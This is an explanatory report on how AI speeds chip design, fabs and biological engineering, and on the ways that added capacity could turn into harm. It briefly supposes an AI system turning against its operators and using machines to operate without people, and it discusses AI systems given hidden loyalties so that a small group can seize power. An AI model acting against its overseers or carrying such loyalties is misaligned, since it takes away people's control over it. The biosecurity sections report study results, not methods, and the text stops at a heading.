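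In the winter of 2025–26, Krishna and colleagues at Verkor, a company that builds AI agents for chip design, gave their agent a 219-word description of a simple processor, along with a simulator and manuals. The agent produced a complete layout in 12 hours. It drafted a design, wrote the code and tests, and compared the processor's behaviour with the simulator's, step by step. When it found that the processor was still executing instructions it should have discarded after a jump to another part of the program, it traced the fault and recommended a fix. The finished design runs at 1.48 GHz, slightly below the 1.6 GHz in the brief, and performs about as well as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, so no fab could make the chip as it stands.

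The agent also made mistakes that an experienced engineer would not. It once reasoned that fewer lines of code would make a circuit faster, which is roughly true of some software but not of hardware, where the parts of a circuit run at the same time. When the brief left out one performance target, the agent sometimes designed a much worse processor. Krishna and colleagues conclude that such systems still need experienced architects, but they expect teams using them to finish even the most complex chips in three to six months. That forecast is about their own product, and a small processor is weak evidence that the agent could help design a chip with billions of transistors that quickly.

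Only two months later, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reported in *Design Conductor 2.0* that a new version of their system, built on April's models, can handle tasks 80 times larger. Given a research paper about compressing the data that language models work with, it took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running such models. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units, and the team ran it on a programmable chip, which engineers can rewire after manufacture. It ran at 125 MHz, which is slow compared with a purpose-built chip. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), published in October, a human set the goals for a processor and approved the work, while agents did the detailed design and checked it on real hardware. One group of models planned and reviewed the work, and a different model did most of the implementation.

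AI may also make chip designers less dependent on the companies that sell design software. These companies' tools take years to learn, so a team that knows one is reluctant to change. Krishna and colleagues expect agents to make switching easier, and their own agent used OpenROAD, a free set of tools. Restricting sales of commercial software would then be a less effective way to control chip design, though a design team would still need a fab's data about its manufacturing process.

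#### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The best evidence from industry on how much AI speeds up chip design is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom for inference (running models rather than training them). OpenAI says it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design is sent for manufacturing, and believes this is a record for an advanced custom chip. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 16 months, starting when OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024. Both figures can be right, and both are below the usual 18 to 36 months. But OpenAI also had a lot of money, a strong team and a partner that has designed chips for decades, so it isn't clear how much of the time saving came from AI.

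OpenAI has published a few narrower measurements, which show gains that are useful but not explosive. It told Shan and colleagues that AI had reduced the area of two types of circuit by 8% and 10%, which leaves room for more computing on the same piece of silicon. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written code for selected parts of one model runs on the chip 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

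The Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are a fairer comparison because they use the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more per megawatt than Rubin and about the same per dollar. They watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the tests were easier than the long, many-step jobs that AI agents do.

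Manufacturing is taking longer than design did. OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the planned output at the end of 2027, two years later. Even if AI had designed the chip overnight, most of the supply would arrive only nine months sooner. OpenAI also still depends heavily on Nvidia, because Jalapeño isn't designed for training (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026).

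Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have their own chips. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) describes Anthropic's effort as a response to a shortage of processors. By November the team had 15 people, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly thought Claude could make their design times shorter than Nvidia's and AMD's (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering*, 2026). The claim needs some caution because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was promoting Claude's chip design skills to investors (The Information, *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*).

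#### Fabs, equipment and packaging

Inside fabs, AI mostly helps engineers find out why chips fail. A wafer, or silicon disc, goes through thousands of steps, and a small change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. AI models search images and sensor readings for the cause, and fixing it raises the yield, the share of chips that work. Equipment makers are also adding AI to their machines. ASML (2025) announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral AI to make its systems more productive and improve customers' yields. Chip makers keep their yield figures secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much AI helps.

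Packaging, the last step, now takes substantial engineering. Jalapeño's tape-out covered the design of the whole package as well as the processor. In 2025, ASML shipped its first machine for advanced packaging, which is up to four times as productive as existing machines. AI design tools may well help with packaging as they do with chips, but there is much less evidence for this.

### Why equipment differs from chips

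An AI chip adds its own computing power to the world's supply. A lithography machine adds a stream of chips for as long as it runs. To take an invented example, suppose each machine makes possible 100,000 chips a year, and a supplier delivers ten machines at the start of every year. The chips made in the first n years are then

100,000 × 10 × n(n + 1)/2,

or 1 million after one year and 15 million after five. If someone stopped deliveries after the first year, the total after five would be only 5 million. A limit on machines therefore has little effect at first and a large one later. The same is true of help with making them. A better machine also has to go through construction and installation before it prints anything, whereas existing fabs can often print a new chip design straight away.

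Very few companies can make this equipment. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the smallest features using light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML makes EUV machines. Each costs about $300 million, weighs 180 tons, and needs parts from specialised suppliers that have their own production limits.

ASML (2026) reported in July that it could make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase that by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. In October, ASML warned that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026). An analyst quoted in LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (2026) thinks TSMC might get 38 machines in 2027 but wants about 45. If TSMC, the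 largest buyer, can't get enough machines, ASML's output is already limiting how fast fabs can expand.

AI could in principle help another company enter this market, but the company would need more than drawings. It would also have to grind mirrors, find or create suppliers, and acquire the unwritten knowledge that ASML's staff have built up over decades. Nobody has yet shown that AI can supply that knowledge.

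### Compute as something scarce and traceable

Proposals to limit dangerous AI often work through chips because chips are easier to find than software. If regulators know how many chips the fabs have made and where most of them are, they can put an upper limit on what anyone could train or run in secret. Roughly,

hidden compute = (chips made − chips located) × power per chip.

If fabs had made 10 million chips and inspectors had located 9.8 million, 200,000 would be missing. If the missing chips came from a new generation that was twice as powerful, they could provide twice as much compute. An unknown fab would be a worse problem, because its chips would not be counted in the 10 million and the regulator's upper limit on missing compute would be too low.

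This counting is feasible because the industry is concentrated. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an older essay about whether governments could delay the emulation of human brains on computers, argues that chip fabs are a natural place to regulate computing. When it was written, fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and the cost of a leading fab had risen from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010. By 2017, TSMC was estimating that its next fab would cost $20 billion. According to the essay, moving production to small, scattered fabs to escape regulation would mean worse chips at much higher prices, because chips get cheaper with scale and experience. That seems likely to deter commercial producers, but a government that wanted an unmonitored supply might accept those drawbacks.

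An efficient new chip weakens the controls only somewhat. At Jalapeño's reported efficiency, a data centre could do the inference work of a 100-megawatt site with about 53 to 67 megawatts, so inspectors looking for large users of electricity might miss it. Inference capacity determines how many AI workers or researchers an owner can run at once. But better software weakens such limits faster. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have tripled the effect of a given amount of compute each year. At that rate, a 1.9-fold gain equals about seven months of software progress. Regulators can also respond by counting computing power instead of chips or megawatts, as long as the new chips come from fabs they already know about, such as those of TSMC, which makes Jalapeño.

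A new maker of lithography equipment would be much harder to accommodate. For now, ASML's sales records largely show who can make the most advanced chips. If a second supplier stayed outside any agreement, a fab could start up without appearing in those records, and its unrecorded output would accumulate every year. The supplier would not need to match ASML. Slower machines and lower yields would make each chip more expensive, but that might not deter a state that wanted to train a model in secret. Davidson and colleagues expect countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, to have a larger role if AI progress comes to depend on building more fabs. Controls that rely on the United States and its allies would then cover less of the world's compute.

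AI help with chip design is more likely to have an effect soon than AI help with chip-making equipment, but regulators can mostly adjust to better designs. Help with equipment may produce no results for years, but if it succeeded, it would undermine the chip count that the other safeguards depend on.

### How much could AI speed up the fabs?

An engineer who builds AI models for a US chip fab argues in detail that the production loop will stay slow. The engineer imagines that an AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed arrives tomorrow, along with capable humanoid robots. The engineer estimates that over the next two to three years, growth in the world's chip output would rise from 7% a year to between 8.4% and 9.1%. For advanced chips, with features below 7 nanometres, it would rise from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%.

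| Output, with today = 100 | After three years, current growth | After three years, with AI and robots | Extra output in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 122.5 | 127.4 to 129.9 | 4% to 6% |
| Advanced chips | 148.2 | 159.3 to 165.1 | 8% to 11% |

Over the three years combined, the fabs would make about 5% to 8% more advanced chips than they would have otherwise. This is far smaller than the growth rates in the previous section. But the engineer reached these figures by raising current growth rates by 20% to 30%, and concedes that this uplift is a guess based on experience, so the percentages are less convincing than the list of bottlenecks behind them.

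| Bottleneck | What stronger AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Design, planning and coordination with suppliers | Lead times of 12 to 18 months, including 7 to 9 to assemble and install a machine |
| Yield | Finding the cause of defects and choosing the next test | Trial wafers that can each take months, and faults that appear only at full volume |
| Fab construction | Layout, logistics and scheduling | About a month for concrete to reach full strength, bad weather, and steps that must follow one another |
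| Equipment testing | Analysis of the results | Weeks or months of running the machine to reveal slow faults |
| Technicians | Training, or replacement by robots | Very little, since entry-level courses take 8 to 10 weeks |

The easiest constraint for AI to remove would be the shortage of skilled people. The industry expects tens of thousands of unfilled technician jobs by 2030, but better training could fill many of them without robots. Robots would be of limited help because advanced fabs already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repair. A humanoid robot that fitted the wrong seal to a $300 million machine could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test such robots for months before relying on them.

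AI's effect on yield is less certain. Reaching an acceptable yield with a new manufacturing process has usually taken one to two years. AI can't move wafers through the fab much faster, but it could reduce the number of trial runs by choosing each one better. If it could simulate the whole process accurately, most trial runs would be unnecessary. The engineer thinks such a simulation is very unlikely, because thousands of steps interact in ways that current physics models don't capture. Steady improvement in simulation would still save some runs, but no one has a good estimate of how many.

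The forecast may be too low, at least for AI chips. It covers the total output of fabs, while 80,000 Hours says that the number of AI chips has been doubling roughly every year. AI chips could outgrow total output for a while, because fabs can make them in place of chips for phones and laptops. If AI chips took up a tenth of advanced capacity, their production could double three times before filling 80% of it. After that, growth would depend on new fabs and better designs. The forecast also leaves out improvements in the chips themselves, which could add far more compute over three years than an extra 8% to 11% of output.

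ASML's plans are another reason to doubt the 14% baseline. ASML expects to ship over 50% more EUV machines in 2026 than in 2025, and plans for a further 30% growth in 2027. Chip output will grow more slowly, since each year's machines add to a much larger number already in use. Still, demand for AI chips has led ASML to expand quickly without humanoid robots or superhuman engineers.

The forecast covers only three years, barely enough time to build one fab, so it leaves open what would happen over the 5 to 20 years in which others expect the hardware loops to take effect. In the forecast, robots also work only as technicians in the fabs, and don't build factories for ASML and its suppliers. Using robots throughout the supply chain would be part of the industrial explosion, and would begin with the same slow construction and testing.

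The engineer names several developments that would justify a higher forecast. One is a way to print tiny circuits without EUV that manufacturers could scale up quickly. Another is an increase in ASML's output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. If ASML goes ahead with its expansion for 2028, its output will reach about 110 machines a year, about a third of that increase.

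## Engineered biological research: why creating organisms is treated differently from studying them

Chips and robots have to be made in factories, but a living cell can copy itself wherever there is food. If a microbe doubled every two hours, one cell would become about 4,000 in a day. This ability to self-replicate is the best reason for putting engineered biology in the same category as robots and chips. An engineered organism can also act on the world after it leaves the laboratory.

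Robots and chips are a concern mainly in large numbers, which take years of visible construction to produce, whereas a small group could in principle cause mass harm with one organism and an ordinary-looking laboratory. A cap on production, which might work for robots, would therefore do little in biology.

Knowledge of a natural disease can help someone make a weapon, even though studying organisms seems safer than creating them because it adds only knowledge to the world. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), divides the path from study to creation into separate achievements. Predicting what a molecule does is the easiest. Harder ones include designing a new protein, generating a whole genome and producing a viable organism. Producing a dangerous one is harder still, because it would need several other traits at once. No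 published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory tests to confirm that it works.

### Where AI takes part in laboratory work

Biological engineers design a molecule or a genetic change, build it, test whether it does what they wanted, and use the results to improve the next design. Many designs fail, so progress depends on how quickly a team can repeat this cycle and how much it learns each time.

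AI has changed the design step most. Language models search the literature and combine findings from different specialities, while models trained on biological data propose new molecules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins that attach to seven chosen targets. Chan and colleagues report that these proteins bound 3 to 300 times as strongly as proteins from earlier methods. Researchers have also used the Evo models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these viruses worked in the laboratory. Later work found that the successful genomes were fairly close to known ones.

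Until recently, a user needed some expertise to run such tools. A language model could explain the steps, but the user had to carry them out. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can now run some design tools themselves. That makes the tools available to more people and lets experts try far more designs. Agents also help plan experiments and work out why experiments failed. One agent, CRISPR-GPT, helped junior researchers plan and complete gene-editing experiments.

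Robots can do some of the building and testing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, an early example that studied yeast genes. Adam started with several competing hypotheses, chose experiments to decide between them, ran these with laboratory robots and revised its estimates. King, who worked on the project, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs and became the model for the "self-driving laboratory", where software uses each round of results to choose the next experiments. More recently, BioMARS, a two-armed robot directed by AI agents, grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

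Physical testing is still slow and expensive. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the cost of generating ideas to fall almost to zero, leaving laboratories with a longer queue of tests. They point to drug development, where the cost of each approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite better computational design. That example is less reassuring about misuse, because much of the cost comes from clinical trials, which somebody making a weapon would not run.

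### How much AI helps people

Bengio and colleagues found that leading AI systems match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues are much less sure how much this raises the risk. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they measure how much AI helps with harmless tasks that call for similar skills. Some developers also withhold their results because the details might be dangerous.

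The early controlled studies found that language models had little effect. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 was at most slightly more useful than the internet alone. In an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, attack plans were about equally viable whether or not the planners had a language model. Neither study found a statistically significant difference, and both tested models that are now several generations old.

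#### Tasks on a computer

More recent studies of computer-based tasks found larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one task each, either with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

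*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, notes that the multiple reflects a rise in accuracy from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with AI help, which suggests that the novices were not using the models well. That could change with practice.

#### Tasks at the bench

The largest public trial of AI assistance in a real laboratory found no clear benefit (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.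 Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

People with AI did tend to get further before they stopped. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from AI slightly reducing the success rate to more than doubling it. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

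Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies were much smaller, with ten participants or fewer, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. In one such study, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues' *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no bench experience attempted a routine exercise with bacteria.

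The UK's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. However, the fivefold figure applies only to written plans. The novices' success also doesn't prove that they needed the AI, since five people in the trial by Hong and colleagues finished the core tasks without it.

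#### Trained biologists

Experts could gain more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and notice more of its mistakes. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a virology planning task with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

Anthropic later ran a defensive exercise with Claude Mythos 5, in which three teams included specialists in the subject and three had only general biologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No team worked without the model, so the time saved was not measured. In a separate misuse trial, five teams of non-experts rated Mythos 5's help as moderate to high at most stages, but all their plans had critical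 gaps. Reviewers found that the model made plans too complicated and underestimated how often laboratory work fails.

These exercises tested planning. No public controlled trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists with lab work, which is probably the most useful thing to know about the near-term risk.

### Do skill and equipment still stand in the way?

Some experts think the main barriers lie outside anything a chatbot can provide, because a would-be attacker has to get equipment and regulated materials, then carry out long procedures without ruining them. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports only the second part of this argument. Its volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, so it didn't test whether they could obtain these themselves. About 94% of them still failed to finish the core tasks, which suggests that skill matters.

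Others think people exaggerate the skill barrier. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis showing that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Accurate instructions don't guarantee that the user has the skill to carry them out, but the models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old and made errors that newer ones may avoid. Even so, nine of the trial's volunteers finished within eight weeks, with no teacher and no colleagues to share the work.

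Much of the disagreement is about who the attacker is likely to be. Chan and colleagues think a person acting alone mostly gains information and is still limited by practical skill. An organised group can pool its members' skills, and someone who already works in a laboratory can get around many of the usual checks. State programmes have less to gain in relative terms because they already have experts, but even a small improvement could matter more in their hands.

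Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, also expected the danger from these tools to come first from well-resourced and technically skilled groups. They mention speculation that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to develop biological weapons in the 1990s, might have succeeded if its scientists had had AI to help with troubleshooting. Nobody can test that, but it describes the case that novice trials are least able to rule out, in which a group has some training and plenty of money but faces a problem it can't solve.

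### Tools that a chat service doesn't control

Anthropic has come close to treating biology as a dangerous domain. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought skilled attackers could make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The September update, Fable 5.1, still had extra safeguards that blocked some biology tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company also offered the same underlying model, with different safeguards, as Mythos 5.1. The biology restrictions go further than Anthropic's written usage policy, which forbids work on weapons, but they apply only to requests that pass through a service Anthropic controls.

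#### Open-weight biological models

Many specialised biology models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. After release, the developer can't take the model back or see what people do with it. One survey counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Bengio and colleagues report that 23% of the 57 (about 13 tools) had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of that group (eight tools) were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

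Chatbot safeguards don't transfer easily to models that take in one DNA sequence and return another. A chatbot can refuse a request because its wording gives some clue to what the user wants, but a DNA sequence gives no such clue. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did with viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further, but the gain was modest, so the filtering may still have been worth doing.

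Limits on compute would miss many of these models too. Moulange and colleagues estimated that RoseTTAFold, a popular model for predicting protein shapes, would cost about $10,000 to train at 2023 prices, whereas GPT-4 reportedly cost $63 million. RoseTTAFold needed at most 3.7 × 10^20 calculations, about 270 times fewer than the 10^23 at which a 2023 US executive order required developers of biological models to report. Newer models such as Evo 2, which was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, need far more compute, so a threshold might cover the largest ones, but it would not cover the small models that university groups around the world build and give away.

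Openness also has real benefits. Other scientists can check a published model and adapt it to a disease that no company finds profitable.

#### Automated laboratories

In three experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, an OpenAI model wrote scripts that directed a commercial liquid-handling robot, and the robot assembled DNA correctly. A laboratory with its own robots could in principle do something similar with a model on its own computers, and no AI company would see the request.

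Automation could also weaken the barrier that stopped most of the volunteers in the trial by Hong and colleagues, because a robot that measures and moves liquids precisely can replace some of the practice a beginner needs. For now, self-driving laboratories usually handle a narrow range of experiments, and people need separate skills to set them up, supply them and repair them. The first people to benefit will therefore probably be those who already have laboratory experience.

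Chan and colleagues recommend that a person approve any safety-critical step and that the system keep a full record of what it does. These precautions would help a responsible laboratory catch a dishonest employee or an AI agent's mistake. They would do little to stop an owner who wanted to make something dangerous, because the owner could switch them off.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is a rare case in which scientists have asked colleagues to stop a line of research because of what it could produce, no matter who does the work. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA is right-handed. A mirror organism would have the opposite forms throughout. None exists, but Glickstein (2026) says in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (RAND) that scientists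 might be able to develop one in the next ten to thirty years.

Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread as an infection or as an invasive species. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes a warning by 38 scientists. In December 2024, scientists called for a moratorium on mirror-life research until they understood the risks better and had proper safeguards. Their argument applies even without bad intentions, because a mirror bacterium that a well-meaning team let escape would be just as dangerous as one that an attacker released. Mirror life therefore fits the idea of a dangerous domain well, although the proposed moratorium covers the research itself rather than AI help with it.

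The synthetic biologist John Glass says that nearly everyone in the field opposes creating a mirror organism (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Deciding which earlier steps to forbid is much harder. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because they last longer in the body and provoke less of an immune response. Researchers have already made mirror proteins, mirror DNA and mirror versions of parts of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. These components could help a drug company manufacture a medicine or bring someone closer to making a living mirror cell. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the worried scientists want a ban, or at least heavy restrictions.

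Another objection is that the danger is hypothetical. A mirror organism might starve outside the laboratory because much of the food it needed would come in the wrong mirror-image form. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment without first making one, so a moratorium has to rest on reasoning, and scientists who doubt that reasoning may resent losing useful research. Still, an unnecessary moratorium would set research back by some years, whereas the harm from allowing a dangerous experiment might be impossible to reverse.

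AI's role in this is uncertain. Some experts expect it to help researchers overcome the remaining obstacles, but current models were trained on very little data about mirror molecules. AI has also not been much help in judging the danger. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes a small study in which trained biologists predicted the effects of mirror bacteria. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without it, partly because the models gave them false information, but the difference was not statistically significant and the models have since improved.

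Mirror life is unusually easy to restrict. No patient depends on a mirror organism and no company sells one, so a ban on making living mirror cells would disrupt little today and still allow most of the related medical research. Robotics and chip design have no similar dividing line, because the machines people want to buy are the same ones that worry supporters of a cap.

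## How added capacity could turn into harm, and whether that is misuse

Robots do no harm until a person or an AI system uses them harmfully. People who want to restrict robots and chips mostly have in mind four ways this could happen. A state could use faster growth to dominate its rivals. A company or political leader could stop needing workers and soldiers. An attacker could take over robots that other people own. Or an AI system could act against its operators and use machines to operate without people. Engineered organisms can cause harm more directly, through a weapon or an accidental release.

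### A state that outgrows its rivals

Suppose one country automates its factories before any other does. It reinvests the output in more robots and chips, and after some years its economy is many times the size of any rival's. Its government can then build more weapons than its rivals can, or tell them that it could.

A lasting difference in growth rates would be enough. In an example from *Introducing Plan A*, American output grows by 150% a year and Chinese output by 100%. One economy therefore multiplies by 2.5 each year and the other by 2. If they start at the same size, the ratio between them after ten years is

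(2.5 / 2)^10 = 1.25^10 ≈ 9.3.

Alexander thinks the United States could then easily crush its rival. The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If the leader grew 110% a year and its rival 100%, the leader would be only 1.6 times as large after ten years. Even in the original example, China's output would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. It would take China a little over three more years to reach the size America had at the ten-year mark, but by then American output would have grown another 19-fold.

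The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. It also describes a policy of seeking American dominance.

Forethought's tentative post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a leading country could gain overwhelming power through economic growth, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Once a country can turn its output into more labour, larger economies may grow faster than smaller ones, so an early lead would widen by itself. Trade between other countries makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries kept trading with one another, they would together be the larger economy and grow faster. A country or alliance would therefore need more than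 half of world output to pull away, which the United States and its allies together already have.

The weakest step is keeping the technology from spreading. A rival can buy a robot, take it apart and copy it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have a strong incentive to help, say, German workers build better robots. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects less leakage, because once AI systems do the research, no human employees will know the secrets and there will be no research jobs for human spies to take. The commenter thinks even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless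 they attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. Less leakage seems plausible for secrets inside a data centre, but buyers could still copy robots sold abroad.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models a race between two economies. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations that varied how quickly technology spreads, how much hardware limits its use, and how much of their income the economies reinvest. The follower caught up in about 20% of them. Between 39% and 62% ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment could move. A leader that far ahead could spend a tenth of its income on hardware, which would be at least ten times the follower's entire annual income.

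These percentages depend on the wide ranges from which Sytsma drew the assumptions at random, so they are not probabilities. About five-eighths of the range for technology assumes that a lead in AI is self-reinforcing, and runs with that assumption produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Only about one in twenty of the other runs produced such a gap. The success of late intervention also depended on this assumption. The strongest set of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, imposed once the leader was five times as rich, prevented a hundredfold gap in 12% of the self-reinforcing cases and 93% of the others.

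Sytsma also stresses that economic dominance is different from the power to coerce. A country with a ninth of its rival's output could still deter an invasion if it had nuclear weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that the United States and China might each fear that the other would use AI to build weapons able to defeat nuclear deterrence. Nobody knows whether such weapons are possible, but the fear of them could drive an arms race.

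### Power without workers or soldiers

Rulers and employers have always depended on other people. Workers can close a factory by going on strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AI systems will not need humans. Once a company or political leader had acquired enough AI systems and robots to do these people's work, and had then made sure that the machines obeyed nobody else, a strike or a mutiny would achieve little.

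*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. A very small group, or even one person, could then suddenly seize power in an established democracy. Such a coup would probably need far fewer robots than an industrial explosion, because the plotters would have to replace only the soldiers in a capital city, not a whole national workforce. A limit on the total number of robots might therefore do little to prevent a coup.

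Harm could also develop more slowly, without anyone planning it. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) expect companies that own advanced robots to depend less on their workers and pay less attention to what those workers want. Customers may also come to rely on the owners for goods that nobody else can make as cheaply. Even in Plan A, a scenario meant to spread power widely, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The government pays everyone a dividend that rises with the production of compute. People might live very well on it, but they could no longer threaten to stop working. They would have to rely on votes and courts for protection, and on whoever controlled the robots being willing to respect both.

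This route is most likely to fail when one person or group tries to get sole command of the machines. Many people design, buy and inspect military and industrial systems, and some of them would probably notice a hidden loyalty. Other companies and agencies would also have their own robots. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for a plotter to corrupt them all. As long as people repair the robots, they can also go on strike.

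### Taking over robots already in use

An attacker doesn't have to build any robots if other people's are easy to hack. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, considers what might happen if AGI could control the millions of robots, vehicles and drones already in use. The attacker would find a security flaw or corrupt a manufacturer's software updates, then give the machines new instructions. A lone criminal could use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone at little personal risk. An organised group could do this repeatedly to terrorise its opponents, and a hostile state could attack infrastructure across a country. In the report's example, an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach endangers a million people nearby and puts a third of US container shipping capacity out of use.

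Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that can move around freely, have skilled hands and carry computers powerful enough to run AGI. Mobility gets a robot to its target, and hands let it use whatever tools it finds there. The onboard AI would let an attacker give a general instruction and leave the robot to work out the details. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less damage. They warn that a single software update could put large numbers of the more capable robots under an enemy's control.

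Even so, Vermeer and colleagues think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if people applied them properly. They think all or nearly all broad bans on combinations of abilities would damage the economy. They would prefer manufacturers to build specialised robots, with no more strength, speed or computing power than the job requires. A cleaning robot would be acceptable in most offices but not in a military command centre, and nobody could sell armed, general-purpose robots with AGI to civilians. The report doesn't cover robots that an enemy state builds for war, so their favourable view of robots in most settings doesn't settle whether one state should worry about another's robot industry.

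The attacker's hardest task would be taking over many robots at once, because different manufacturers use different software and owners who notice something wrong can switch a robot off. Most of the machines Vermeer and colleagues count also lack hands, since they are vehicles, drones and similar devices. A flaw shared by many models would make the attack much easier, which is one of the report's reasons for concern about a market dominated by a few Chinese suppliers.

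Restricting AI help with robot design might mean fewer robots to hijack, but engineers would also lose some help in finding and fixing the flaws that hijackers use.

#### Whether the AI would refuse

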